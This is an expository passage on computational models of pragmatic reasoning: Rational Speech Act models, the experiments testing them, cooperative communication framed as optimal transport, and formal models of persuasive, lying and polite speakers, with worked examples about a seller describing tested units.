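| RSA (α = 1, even prior) | 60% | 60% |
| First experiment | 49% | 46% |
| Second experiment | 64% | 45% |
| Third experiment | 61% | 37% |

The model does well with colour words from the second experiment on, but badly with shape words throughout. Neither RSA nor the literal model explains the difference.

The speakers behaved much as RSA predicts. Asked to name the blue mitt, 94% said "mitt", and 90% called the green boot "green". For the blue boot, 32% said "blue" and 68% said "boot". A listener who knew these figures and considered each object equally likely beforehand should have picked the blue boot 84% of the time on hearing "blue" and 87% on hearing "boot". Real speakers gave listeners better evidence than the model assumes, but the listeners in the same experiment hardly used it.

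One possible defence is that the task gave too little context to bring out ordinary conversational reasoning. Frank and his colleagues had conceded that the one-trial format "eliminates much (but hopefully not all) of the contextual details". Sikos and colleagues tried to address this in their third experiment by telling participants that a villain had planted a bomb and that a remote partner would help them disarm it. People found this version more engaging, but listeners reasoned no better. This version was still a single click with a fictional partner, so the defence remains possible.

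### Laura's letters

Better evidence against the literal model comes from an experiment that varies what the speaker knows while keeping the words the same. In Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), *Knowledge and Implicature*, 50 people read stories such as one about Laura, who has received three letters. Letters to her company almost always have checks inside. She says on the phone how many she has looked at, and adds, "Some of the letters have checks inside." Participants were asked how many of the three have checks.

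In the model, a speaker who is unsure of the state averages the utility of each utterance over the states she thinks possible. If an utterance would be false in any of them, its average utility is minus infinity and she won't say it. A seller who has tested only two of her three units, and seen both pass, therefore can't say "all passed". If the buyer knows that she tested two, "some passed" no longer counts against w = 3. He gives w = 3 a probability of 0.375, the same as w = 2, compared with 0.11 when she has tested all three.

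Participants responded in the same way. When Laura had opened all three letters, they bet much less on three checks than on two, although the story had led them to expect checks in nearly every letter. When she had opened only one or two, they bet at least as much on three as on two. A literal listener has no reason to treat these cases differently, because he ignores why she said "some".

This analysis left out trials in which the participant didn't accept what the story implied about Laura's knowledge. Some people suspected, for instance, that she knew about the letters she hadn't opened. The model's correlation with the average bets was 0.96 without those trials (at α = 3.4), and 0.95 when every trial was included and the suspicions were built into the model. The model matched individuals' bets less closely, with a median correlation of 0.75.

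Some linguists hold that grammar, rather than reasoning about speakers, produces "not all". They could explain the first experiment by adding that a speaker's ignorance stops this process. A second experiment, with 50 more people, makes that explanation harder to defend. Laura has now opened two letters and says that one has a check. The unopened letter could bring the total to two but not to three, so the listener should doubt "three" but not "two". People bet accordingly, putting significantly more on one check than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two.

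### Later tests

Recent work also suggests that listeners consider who is speaking. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a reference game from 2025 in which adults interpreted an ambiguous message that supposedly came from either another adult or a four-year-old. They drew the pragmatic inference less strongly when they thought a child had sent the message. Individuals varied a good deal, which may help explain why one-trial experiments with different participants get conflicting results.

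People seem to reason more pragmatically about ordinary sentences in context than about coloured shapes. In an experiment in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), people read a short context and an utterance, then chose between a literal interpretation, a pragmatic one and two distractors. The regression estimate implies about 58 literal choices for every 100 pragmatic ones, and few people chose a distractor. The paper's models also generate the alternative utterances themselves, whereas in RSA the modeller supplies them.

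Language models offer another test of whether speaking and listening are linked as RSA assumes. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models about sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The models mostly recognised that this is odd to assert. But when asked who might say it, they included speakers who, according to the models' own separate answers, would not. Standard RSA also has trouble with the sentence, because it lets S1 say anything true, and the sentence can be true. Zheng and colleagues had to replace the truth term with a rule about what a speaker may assert. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that many language models judge pragmatic wording better than they produce it, whereas the people in the boot-and-mitt games were better speakers than listeners.

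Goodman and Frank have since helped to build a system in which AI agents write models of human behaviour, design experiments to tell the models apart and run those experiments on paid participants online (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026, *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*). In reference games, the agents found models that predicted people's choices better than any of the published models they started from, including RSA. The new models can be much more complicated, and removing parts of them showed that much of the complexity was needed for the fit. RSA's three short equations are no longer the best available tool for predicting which object people will click on, but they remain useful for working out how an interpretation should change when the speaker's knowledge, costs or goals change.

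## Cooperative communication as optimal transport

The pedagogy model and RSA use nearly the same recursion but stop it at different points. Wang and colleagues, including Patrick Shafto, found that this recursion solves a known mathematical problem, optimal transport. They had looked for such a problem so that general results about it would apply to communication, including results on how much goes wrong when speaker and listener have slightly different ideas of the language or of each other.

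### Utterances, states and totals

In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. An answer is a transport plan, a table showing how much earth goes from each place in the old pile to each place in the new one. Each row must add up to the amount of earth at one place in the old pile, and each column to the amount needed at one place in the new pile.

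In the communication version, the rows are utterances and the columns are states. The entry P(u, w) is the probability that the state is w and the speaker says u. Each column total is the probability of a state before anyone speaks, and each row total is how often the speaker uses an utterance overall. Wang and colleagues treat both sets of totals as common ground. This is the biggest difference from RSA, where the overall frequency of "some" follows from the speaker's choices and nobody needs to know it in advance.

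The effort of pairing an utterance with a state is

C(u, w) = −log L(w | u) + S(u)

The first term is the listener's surprise at the truth after hearing u, and S(u) is the expense of producing u. The listener has a matching cost table, built from the negative log of the probability that the speaker would say u in state w. The speaker's best plan is the table with the required totals that minimizes

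average cost − H(P)/λ

where H(P) is the entropy of the whole table. With a large λ the entropy hardly counts, and the speaker greedily sticks to the cheapest pairings. With a small λ she chooses almost without regard to the state, as far as the truth allows. Since the totals are fixed, rewarding entropy is equivalent to charging a price of 1/λ for each unit of information that the utterances carry about the states.

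The solution always has the form

P(u, w) = a(u) × exp(−λ C(u, w)) × b(w)

so each row of the table exp(−λC) gets one multiplier and each column gets another. To find them, scale every row to its required total, then every column (which spoils the rows), then the rows again, and so on. This is Sinkhorn scaling. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) describes it as "one of the most frequently reinvented algorithms in science" and lists a dozen or so other names for it, among them raking and the RAS algorithm. The multipliers can vary a little, because doubling all the a's and halving all the b's changes nothing, but *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) shows that the resulting plan is unique.

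If utterances have no cost, exp(−λC) is L(w | u) raised to the power λ, which is the softmax rule with λ in place of α. If they do, the cost S(u) multiplies the whole row for u by a constant, which the next row scaling removes. The certificate that made RSA's seller less willing to say "all passed" therefore does not affect the finished plan, unless it also changes how often everyone expects to hear "all passed".

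### The seller's plan

Each of the seller's four states has a total of 1/4. If she says "none passed" a quarter of the time, "some passed" half the time and "all passed" a quarter of the time, only one table has these totals and no false statements.

| | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "none passed" | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| "some passed" | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
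| "all passed" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

You can fill it in by hand. If one or two units passed, "some" is the only true sentence, so those two states account for its whole total of 1/2, and w = 3 gets nothing. A buyer who hears "some passed" is therefore certain that at least one unit failed. That certainty is stronger than Grice's implicature, which the seller could cancel.

Scaling reaches the same table very slowly. It starts from the literal buyer, who gives w = 3 a probability of 1/3 after "some".

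| Round | Seller's chance of saying "some" when all three passed | Buyer's belief in w = 3 after "some" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 66 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Multiplication can shrink a positive entry but never make it zero, so an entry whose limit is zero approaches it slowly. The belief in the A/B lesson approached 1 slowly for the same reason. The first round also differs from RSA, whose seller says "some" only 25% of the time when all three passed. Here she favours "some" because its row total is twice that of "all", which has the same effect as lowering its cost by 0.69.

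In this example the totals alone determine the result. If they were 9/16 for "some" and 3/16 for "all", the seller would have to say "some" a quarter of the time when all three passed, and the buyer's belief in w = 3 would be 1/9, exactly as in RSA. The value of λ makes no difference in either case, since only one table fits the totals. So the transport model derives "not all" from "some" only when it is given the right frequencies.

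The neutral choice of equal totals, with each sentence used a third of the time, is impossible here because "none passed" is true only in w = 0. A truthful seller therefore can't say it more than a quarter of the time, and she has to say "some" at least half the time. If you run the scaling with equal totals, it eventually alternates between two tables, one with the right row totals and one with the right column totals. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, proved that every table without an empty row or column settles into either a single plan or a pair like this, in which one table describes the listener and the other the speaker. The seller's pair works well. She says "some" for one or two good units and "all" for three, and the buyer interprets her accordingly. These choices imply overall frequencies of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which reasonably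 justifies the totals above, but the totals are then a result of the recursion again and no longer something the two people had to know beforehand.

### Pedagogy and RSA as amounts of scaling

If all utterances start with equal weight, scaling the columns of the literal listener's table once gives RSA's speaker, S1. Scaling the rows of the result gives its listener, L1. Shafto's model of teachers and learners repeats the two scalings until the table stops changing. Wang and colleagues fit several other models into the same scheme, including some from robotics and machine learning.

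| Model | What it describes | Amount of scaling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian pedagogy | Teachers and learners | Until it settles | Probabilistic |
| RSA | Speakers and listeners | One or two steps | Probabilistic |
| Naive utility calculus | Inferring people's costs and rewards from their actions | One step | Probabilistic |
| Machine teaching | Picking training examples for an algorithm | One step | Always the best option |
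| Value alignment | A person showing a robot what she wants | One step | Always the best option |

The match is exact only when λ and α are both 1. At other values, RSA and the pedagogy model apply the power α in every round, while the transport model applies λ once, when it builds the starting table. In the example of the two grey paint samples, ten rounds of RSA with α = 1.2 raised the listener's odds from 4:1 to more than 5,000:1. The transport plan with λ = 1.2 has odds of 5.3:1, and further scaling does not change them. The runaway precision and runaway vagueness that Zaslavsky and colleagues found in RSA therefore do not arise in the transport version.

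One clear advantage of full scaling over a single step is that the speaker doesn't need to know how sophisticated her listener is. S1 fits her words to a literal listener, so she may choose badly for a listener who already reasons about her. With full scaling, the finished plan is the same whether she starts from L0 or from L1, because both tables come from rescaling the rows and columns of the same original.

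### When the two tables differ

Wang and colleagues measure how well a speaker and listener understand each other using the Cooperative Index, from *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017). For each state, they average the probability that the listener assigns to that state after each utterance, weighted by how likely the speaker is to choose that utterance. The index is the average of these values over all the states. It is 0.67 for RSA's seller and buyer (S1 and L1) and 0.75 for the finished plan. The index can't exceed 0.75 here because three utterances can't separate four states.

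Real speakers and listeners never share exactly the same table of meanings or the same prior beliefs. Wang and colleagues proved that the finished plan is a continuous function of the table and of both sets of totals, so as the differences between two people shrink towards zero, so do the differences between their plans. If the two people's tables have no zeros, or have them in the same places, the plan is also a smooth function. Two people who discover a mismatch could then use its gradient to correct their plans approximately without starting again. In simulations, this correction worked very well when the meanings had changed but only modestly when the totals had.

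Continuity doesn't say how small a difference has to be before it is harmless. One of Wang and colleagues' own examples has three utterances and three states. The speaker's table is

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utterance 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Utterance 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Utterance 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With equal totals, her plan pairs utterance 1 with state 1, 2 with 2 and 3 with 3, because any other complete pairing would require a combination she considers impossible. The 5 and the 6 don't affect this, and a listener with 500 in place of the 5 would still understand her perfectly. But if the listener's table has 0.1 instead of 0 in the bottom left corner, a second complete pairing becomes possible, with a weight of 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3, compared with 1 for hers. With λ = 1, the Cooperative Index then drops from 1 to 0.41. Even an entry of 0.001 lowers it to about 0.76. The plan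 changes continuously with the table, but very steeply near this one.

Greedier choice makes such mismatches worse. The *leading diagonal* of a table is the complete pairing of utterances with states whose entries have the largest product. As λ grows, the plan concentrates on it. If both people have the same leading diagonal and no other pairing ties with it, they reach a perfect code. In the example, their leading diagonals differ, and the index falls from 0.41 at λ = 1 to 0.32 at λ = 2 (the paper prints 0.25, which is the value for λ = 3) and then towards zero. A speaker who always chooses the best utterance therefore relies on the listener to agree with her about which is best. If two pairings are nearly tied, a 2% disagreement about the entries is enough to give the two people different leading diagonals.

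Wang and colleagues also simulated mismatches in large random tables, with a million samples for each plotted point. They changed 3% of the entries in one person's table and compared full scaling with a single step. The single step lost more of its effectiveness as the changes grew. Full scaling was also more likely to beat the single step in larger tables, from 25 × 25 to 400 × 400, and its plans changed less. In other simulations, with 30% of the entries changed and λ between 0.1 and 40, the gap between matched and mismatched pairs widened as λ increased. Both methods were more robust to differences in prior beliefs than to differences in the table of meanings.

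These results favour full scaling, but random tables are not much like languages. Someone who misunderstands a word probably misunderstands it in many related situations, whereas the simulations scattered the errors at random.

### The same data on "some"

The comparison with people is much smaller. Wang and colleagues took the average bets from Goodman and Stuhlmüller's 2013 experiment, in a version where the speaker describes how many of three apples are red, using the seller's "none", "some" and "all". RSA used its earlier settings, with λ = 3.4 and a 0.62 chance that each apple is red. For full scaling, a chance of 0.82 fitted best, whatever the value of λ. Both models predicted that "some" would lower people's bets on three.

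Another example uses number words. If "two" literally means "at least two", then "Two of the apples are red" is true when all three are red. With full scaling, each number word refers to exactly one state, and the Cooperative Index reaches 1. After one step of reasoning, the index is 0.5. People usually take "two" to mean exactly two, so full scaling is closer to their behaviour here. But they would behave the same way if "two" literally meant "exactly two".

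The data are compatible with full scaling, but they can't show that people do it. The two models made different assumptions about how common red apples are, and with only four states and three sentences, neither was likely to fail. The experiment also gave speaker and listener the same language and the same aim, so it didn't test the robustness results. In harder tasks, people tended to guess once the problem needed deeper reasoning, which counts against full scaling as a description of how people think.

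A model that looks for an equilibrium between speaker and listener can nevertheless predict human judgements well. In Regularized Conventions, a model published by Jacob, Farina and Andreas in 2024, speaker and listener search for an equilibrium that communicates well while staying close to the default meanings of the words. On several datasets, it matched or improved on RSA's predictions. Staying close to default meanings stops them from drifting into an efficient private code. The transport model has to prevent this through its starting table.

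### Lessons with many examples

Teaching usually takes more than one example. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020), the teacher and learner rescale their shared table before every example, using the learner's current beliefs as the new totals for the hypotheses. The teacher can work out those beliefs because she knows his initial beliefs and the examples she has shown him. In one illustration, she walks across a grid towards a goal on the left, and the learner has to guess whether she is heading there or to a goal on the right. Moving left or up would bring her closer to the left-hand goal, so someone who only wanted to reach it would choose either. But moving up would also bring her closer to the other goal, so the teacher tends to move left.

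The learner's belief converges to the truth if the table has no zeros, the hypotheses are distinguishable, and there are at least as many possible examples as hypotheses. It usually converges faster than it would with examples drawn at random from the true hypothesis. For square tables with more than 17 rows, the cooperative pair had the faster long-run rate in all 100 million tables sampled.

Learning faster makes the learner depend on the teacher knowing what he believes. An ordinary Bayesian learner who sees random examples will eventually find the truth from any starting beliefs that don't rule it out, and nobody else needs to know those beliefs. The cooperative teacher, by contrast, chooses examples based on what she thinks the learner currently believes. Once she thinks he is certain of the truth, she has nothing left to convey, and her examples become random. If he is actually only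 80% sure, he will still treat these examples as carefully chosen, and he will end up certain of the right answer about 80% of the time and of a wrong one otherwise.

From simulations with three and four hypotheses, the same researchers conjecture that if a teacher misjudges a learner's starting beliefs by less than ε, the learner's probability of failing to learn the truth should be below ε divided by the probability she thinks he gave the truth at the start. For example, if she thinks he started at 0.2 and is off by 0.02, he would have at most a 10% chance of failing. The limit is much weaker for the learners who most need a teacher, those who start out thinking the truth very unlikely.

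### Totals as preferences

Wang, Wang and Shafto's *Generalized Belief Transport* (2023) replaces the fixed totals with preferences of adjustable strength. One parameter sets the weight of entropy, as 1/λ did. Two others set how heavily the learner penalises departures from the totals for examples and for hypotheses, respectively. An ordinary Bayesian learner keeps strictly to the prior over hypotheses and ignores the totals for examples, while a cooperative learner keeps strictly to both. A continuous range of learners lies between them.

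This also removes the seller's difficulty with impossible totals, because a plan can now miss them and incur a penalty. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller picks a true sentence at random. If he gives no weight to how often he expects each sentence, he assigns probability 1/5 to w = 3 after hearing "some". If he expects to hear "some" half the time and gives this expectation more and more weight, that probability falls to zero.

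The framework also partly addresses a problem that Bayesian pedagogy left open, where the learner has never considered the true hypothesis. An ordinary Bayesian learner settles on whichever of his existing hypotheses is closest to the true one. A learner who keeps strictly to both sets of totals, and who knows how often each example really occurs, instead reshapes one of his hypotheses until it predicts the examples exactly. Which one he reshapes depends partly on the examples he happens to see, and the probability that he reshapes a given hypothesis equals his starting belief in it. But he learns only how often the source produces each example, so he could learn the habits of a consistent deceiver just as accurately without learning what the deceiver was hiding.

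### Shared beliefs and shared aims

All of these robustness results concern two people who share a goal but differ in their beliefs. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* makes this assumption explicit, defining cooperation as having "the same goal, that the learner infer the intended hypothesis". The adjustable learners of *Generalized Belief Transport* can treat a source as helpful or neutral, but no setting corresponds to the negative α that Alister and colleagues used to describe a provider who wants the learner to miss the truth.

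The seller in the earlier example has three good units but says "some passed" to keep them for another customer. She and the buyer share the same table of meanings, prior beliefs and expectations about how often people say "some". By the theorem's measure they don't differ at all, so their plans should match perfectly. Yet she misleads him, and each further round of reasoning makes this worse, as it does in RSA. Full scaling worked better than a single step when beliefs differed, but here it leads him to rule out that she has three good units.

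The theorem does not cover this seller if her aim is treated as just another difference in the table. Describing her as a cooperative speaker for whom "all passed" is never available changes an entry from 1 to 0, which is not a small difference. It also leaves the "all passed" row empty, so no plan can give that row the total of 1/4 that the buyer expects, and the theorem applies only when both plans exist. A persuasive seller raises a different difficulty, since her goal changes the costs that the plan is meant to minimize.

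## What changes in the equations when the speaker has another goal

To give the speaker another goal, modellers usually leave the listener's equation alone and add a term to the speaker's utility:

U(u, w) = ω × log L0(w | u) + β × G(u) − C(u)

The first term is the informational utility, now weighted by ω. G(u) measures how well utterance u serves the other goal, β is the weight on that goal, and C(u) is the utterance's cost, as in RSA. With ω = 1 and β = 0, S1 is the ordinary RSA speaker.

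The published models define G differently. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, the speaker wants the listener to believe in a goal state w*, which may not be the true one. There G(u) is log L0(w* | u), and ω stays at 1. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (2020), begin with a speaker who wants the listener to feel good. Her G(u) is the average value to the listener of the states he considers possible after hearing u. If the buyer built the three units himself and each pass is worth one point to him, "none passed" scores 0, "some passed" scores 2 and "all passed" scores 3.

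The two models also weight goals differently. For Yoon and colleagues' first speaker, the weights on kindness and informing add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. The persuasive speaker keeps the full weight on informing and adds β times a persuasive term. A formalized version of *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* shows that this is the same as mixing the two goals in the proportions 1 to β and then multiplying everything by 1 + β. Raising β from 0 to 2 therefore gives persuasion two thirds of the weight and effectively triples α, so β and a kindness weight are not on the same scale.

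In both models, G depends on the utterance but not on the true state. Yoon and colleagues point out that this assumes the listener starts with no information of his own about the truth. If the buyer had already seen smoke coming from one unit, "all passed" would cheer him less, and how much less would depend on the state.

The results below come from applying these published equations to the seller with three units. The papers do not report them. Unless stated otherwise, ω and α are 1 and utterances have no other cost.

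### A known goal works like a price on words

The softmax rule adds βG(u) and subtracts C(u), and neither depends on the state, so the goal is a negative cost. Suppose β = 2 and the seller wants the buyer to believe that all three units passed. "All passed" makes the literal buyer certain of this, so its G is 0. "Some passed" leads him to give it a probability of 1/3, so its G is −1.10. She chooses her words exactly as an honest seller would if "some passed" had an extra cost of 2.20.

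A pragmatic buyer who knows her goal and its weight can allow for it. Writing out his use of Bayes' rule gives

L1(w | u) ∝ P(w) × L0(w | u)^(αω) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(α × utility) over everything the seller could have said in state w. The bonus for the utterance he actually heard has dropped out, because it multiplies his score for every state by the same amount. Her goal reaches him only through Z(w), which is large in states where she had something that suited her better.

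If all three units passed, the persuasive seller prefers "all" to "some" by 27 to 1, so she says "some" one time in 28. If one or two passed, "some" is still the only true sentence. A buyer who hears "some" therefore assigns w = 3 a probability of 1/57, or about 0.02, compared with 0.11 when the seller is honest.

An honest seller with α = 3 would also say "some" one time in 28. When the state the seller wants him to believe in is the true one, the most informative statement is also the most persuasive, and β only makes her more likely to choose it. In the other states, she has only one true statement available. So this example can't distinguish a persuader from an unusually careful honest speaker. An experiment that could would need states in which she has several true statements to choose from and the most persuasive one isn't the most informative. The contest with sticks does this, because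 every stick she could show is equally informative.

The persuasive equation also fails if no units passed, because it leaves the seller with nothing to say. "None passed" is then the only true sentence, but its G is minus infinity because it rules out the state she wants the buyer to believe in. The figures above assume that she says "none" anyway. The kind seller doesn't have this problem, because "none passed" scores 0 rather than minus infinity.

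### Fixed totals cancel the goal

In the transport model, the goal term βG(u) adds a constant to the row for u, so it drops out, as the cost of the certificate did. The kind, persuasive and honest sellers therefore all end up with the same plan.

A teacher who grades on a curve is in the same position. If she must give exactly ten As, she can only decide who gets them. Similarly, if the seller must say "all passed" a quarter of the time, the average of G is the same under every plan that keeps to the totals. The teacher can still favour a particular pupil, and a seller whose goal depends on the state can still act on that goal. Wang and colleagues state that two tables lead to the same plan if and only if they agree on certain ratios between products of their entries. Multiplying a whole row by a constant leaves those ratios unchanged, but the informational weight ω changes them in the same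 way as λ does.

It is doubtful that people hold each other to fixed totals, and relaxing the totals lets the speaker's goal affect the result again. The adjustable penalties that Wang and colleagues gave learners in *Generalized Belief Transport* also work for the seller. If the state totals stay fixed and the expected frequencies of "none", "some" and "all" are those of the honest RSA seller (1/4, 9/16 and 3/16), then with β = 2 the result depends on how heavily the persuasive seller penalises departures from these frequencies.

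| Penalty on unusual frequencies | Seller's chance of saying "some" when all three passed | Buyer's belief in w = 3 after "some" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.07 |
| Unlimited (fixed totals) | 25% | 0.11 |

The seller is RSA's persuasive seller when there is no penalty and is indistinguishable from the honest seller when the penalty is unlimited. For a penalty p between these extremes, her goal has the same effect as a change in the expected frequencies. She acts like an honest seller who expects to use each sentence u exp(βG(u)/p) times as often as before, up to a common factor.

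RSA fixes the total for each state but leaves the total for each utterance free, which can make the speaker uninformative. Zaslavsky and colleagues analysed utterance costs when every word fits every state at least a little. If α is at most 1, their objective is highest when the speaker ignores the state and picks each word with probability proportional to exp(−αC(u)). If a goal term G replaces the cost, the optimal speaker is a persuader who repeats her favourite slogans at the same rate whatever the facts are, so the listener learns nothing from them. This result applies to unlimited recursion with a fixed G. After a single round, the listener would still learn something from her words.

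### How false is a false statement?

None of these sellers lies, because with strict meanings the informational utility of a false sentence is minus infinity. The persuasive term is the logarithm of a probability, so it can add at most 0. A seller with two good units will never say "all passed", however large β is. More rounds of reasoning don't change this, since Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that no round of RSA makes a speaker use a word in a state where it is false.

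The usual remedy is to give a false statement a small truth value ε instead of 0. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* allows for this in its definition of the literal listener, although its speakers could only show real sticks, so ε made no difference there. It makes a great deal of difference to the seller. If two units passed, her odds of saying "all" rather than "some" are

ε × ((3 + ε) / (1 + 3ε))^(1 + β) ≈ ε × 3^(1 + β)

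At β = 4, the odds of a lie are about 2.1 if ε is 0.01 and 0.24 if it is 0.001. A seller with the same goal and the same weight on it therefore lies about two times in three at the first value and one time in five at the second. A lie is as likely as the truth when β is about 3.3 for an ε of 0.01, and about 5.3 for an ε of 0.001. When a modeller fits β to how often people lie, the result therefore depends on their guess about ε.

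A smaller ε can mean more lies. If no units passed, the odds of "all" against "none" are ε^(1 − β), which rise as ε shrinks when β > 1.

| Odds of a lie at β = 4 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Two units passed: "all" against "some" | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| No units passed: "all" against "none" | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

A smaller ε makes the false "all passed" worse for informing, but it makes the true "none passed" even worse for persuading. The second effect is larger when β is above 1. This happens because the seller's goal uses a logarithm, which gives a very large penalty to any sentence that nearly excludes w*. A goal like the polite speaker's, which adds up the value of the states, has no such effect.

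The odds of "all" against "some" are also the same whether one unit passed or two. Most people would consider it a bigger lie to turn one into three than two into three, but ε only marks a sentence as false, not how false it is. For states that have a natural order, Scontras and colleagues mention the alternative of measuring how close the listener's beliefs come to the true state. If the seller minimizes the average distance between the buyer's guess and the truth, lies carry a finite penalty even with strict meanings, and bigger lies carry a larger one. A seller with no persuasive goal then has odds of "all" against "some" of 0.72 if two units passed and 0.37 if one did. The bigger lie is correctly less likely, but both odds are far too high for someone with no reason to lie, so she would need a much higher α.

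It is also unclear what ε measures. It could be a property of the sentence, as "all passed" might be loosely acceptable if the third unit failed on a technicality. Yoon and colleagues take this approach and estimate their word meanings partly from the judgements of 51 people, who might accept "good" for a mediocre poem. The speakers in their model can give false praise because the praise is rarely completely false. A survey of this size can measure slightly loose meanings, but not the tiny values of ε that matter for outright lies. If 1% of people would accept "all passed" when only two of the three units had, a sample of 51 would include none of them about 60% of the time.

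Alternatively, ε could measure the listener's doubt. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) assumes a naive listener who believes each stated fact with probability 1 − ε. This ε is easier to estimate, since we can ask people how much they trust a speaker. But in the seller's equation, it strangely implies that if two units passed, she lies less to a more trusting buyer, because the truth would surprise him more and she still cares about that. A seller who exploited trust would have to care less about informing people, which means a smaller ω.

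### A liar everybody knows about

A negative ω describes a speaker who wants the listener to be wrong. Alister and colleagues use a negative α to model providers like this who may not state anything false. Without that restriction, and with strict meanings, a false statement would now have a utility of plus infinity, so ε is needed again.

Suppose a unit has either passed or failed, with equal odds, and a seller can say "passed" or "failed". With ε = 0.01 and ω = 1, she is 100 times as likely to tell the truth as to lie. With ω = −1, she is 100 times as likely to lie. A buyer who knows which seller he is dealing with believes the first and reverses whatever the second says. He ends up 99% sure of the truth in both cases, because the second seller has only swapped the meanings of the two words. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016), a survey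 of logical models, reports a similar argument against giving software agents a special message type for lying, which is that an agent who publicly announces that he is lying can't really lie.

With more states, a known liar can withhold some information. If there are three equally likely states with a name for each, and she picks one of the two false names at random, the listener can rule out the state she named and gives the other two even odds. He learns less than he would from an honest speaker, but he isn't misled. The same is true of a seller with ω = −1 who must tell the truth. If all three units passed, she says "some" 75% of the time, and a buyer who knows this gives w = 3 a probability of 0.27 after hearing "some". That is close to the literal buyer's 1/3, because he knows not to draw Grice's inference.

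Persuaders face the same limit. The earlier seller, with β = 4 and ε = 0.01, often says "all passed" when it is false. Hearing this, the literal buyer would be 97% sure that all three had passed, while a buyer who knows her weights would go only from 25% to 30%. Whatever her weights are, if he knows them and reasons correctly, his belief in w = 3, averaged over everything she might say, is still 1/4. She can mislead him on average only if he is wrong or unsure about her weights, or doesn't reason this far. But S1 chooses her words for the literal buyer, so she lies just as often to a buyer who knows her weights.

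### Rules about what a speaker may assert

Instead of adjusting how false a sentence is, a modeller can specify when the speaker is allowed to say it. Zheng and colleagues split the informational utility into two parts, one for whether the sentence is true and one for how few states it fits. They replaced the first part with a table of permissions. When the states are equally likely, the speaker becomes

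S1(u | w) ∝ A(w, u) / N(u)

where A(w, u) is 1 if the rules allow u in state w and 0 if they don't, and N(u) is the number of states in which u is true. A state now has to include the speaker's evidence and beliefs as well as the facts.

They compared several sets of rules. Suppose the test light showed that the third unit failed, but the seller is convinced that the light is faulty. Under a justification norm (assert only what your evidence supports), she may not say "all passed". Under a belief norm (assert only what you believe), she may. Under the original rule, whether she may say it depends on whether the unit really works, which she cannot know. When Zheng and colleagues asked language models what a speaker would say in such cases, nearly all of them allowed the speaker to assert what she believed against her own evidence.

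A belief norm, which requires speakers to say only what they believe, handles honest mistakes well, and breaking it matches the traditional definition of lying. But a model with this norm can't represent a liar, because it assigns probability 0 to any sentence the speaker doesn't believe, just as a truth norm assigns probability 0 to any false sentence.

Changing the table to permit the lie doesn't work either. Suppose two units passed, the seller knows it, and the rules allow her to say "all passed" as well as "some passed". "All" fits one state and "some" fits three, so she says "all" 75% of the time, even though she has nothing to gain. The second part of the utility now depends on how specific a sentence is, not on whether it leads the listener to the truth. That is reasonable for someone reading a text aloud, one of the cases the table was built for, but it would give a seller a reason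 to lie just because lying is permitted.

Logical models classify speakers without predicting how often they will say anything. In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), an assertion is honest if the speaker believes it and dishonest if she doesn't, whether or not it is true. This distinguishes Sartre's prisoner, who tells a truth he believes to be a lie, from an honest witness. However, the model treats not believing a claim as believing it false, so it can't represent a seller who says "all passed" without having tested any units or caring whether they passed. Zheng and colleagues' table can represent her, since some of its states describe a speaker with no view, and both norms forbid her to speak as if she had one.

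A model of lying must include a rule that the sender can break, with a penalty for breaking it. *Truth and Deception* (2026), which models strategic communication, penalizes the sender separately for saying something literally untrue and for creating a false impression. A higher penalty for untruths makes the sender less biased but her messages noisier, so the receiver's belief becomes less precise. Her messages become more informative, but with more predictable bias, when the penalty for false impressions is higher.

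The general utility already contains something like the second penalty, since the informational term lowers the speaker's utility according to the listener's surprise at the truth. It has nothing like the first, which can be added by subtracting a fixed amount κ whenever the speaker says something she believes is false. If two units passed, this multiplies the odds of "all" against "some" by exp(−κ), so raising κ by 2.3 has about the same effect as making ε ten times smaller. Nobody could distinguish the two changes using that state alone.

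ε and κ have different effects on a speaker who doesn't care whether the listener learns the truth. With ω = 0 and β = 4, the seller with two good units prefers "all" to "some" by about 80 to 1. ε hardly matters, because it deterred her only through the informing term, which now has no weight. A κ of 6 reduces the odds to about 0.2. If all three units had passed and she wanted to keep them for another customer, the same κ would not stop her from saying "some passed", because that is true. The gambler who tells his wife only about his poker winnings is also willing to mislead but not to lie. Weights on informing and persuading can't describe him without a separate term for lying. Fixed totals would not cancel that term, because it depends on the state as well as the words.

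## Polite speakers

Bob recites a poem that Ann thinks is awful, and asks her how it was. She would say "It was terrible" if she only wanted to inform him, or "It was amazing" if she only wanted to please him. Many people would instead say "It wasn't terrible", even though it is less informative than the blunt answer and less cheering than the white lie. Yoon and colleagues explain this choice by proposing that Ann also wants Bob to see her as someone who cares about both honesty and kindness.

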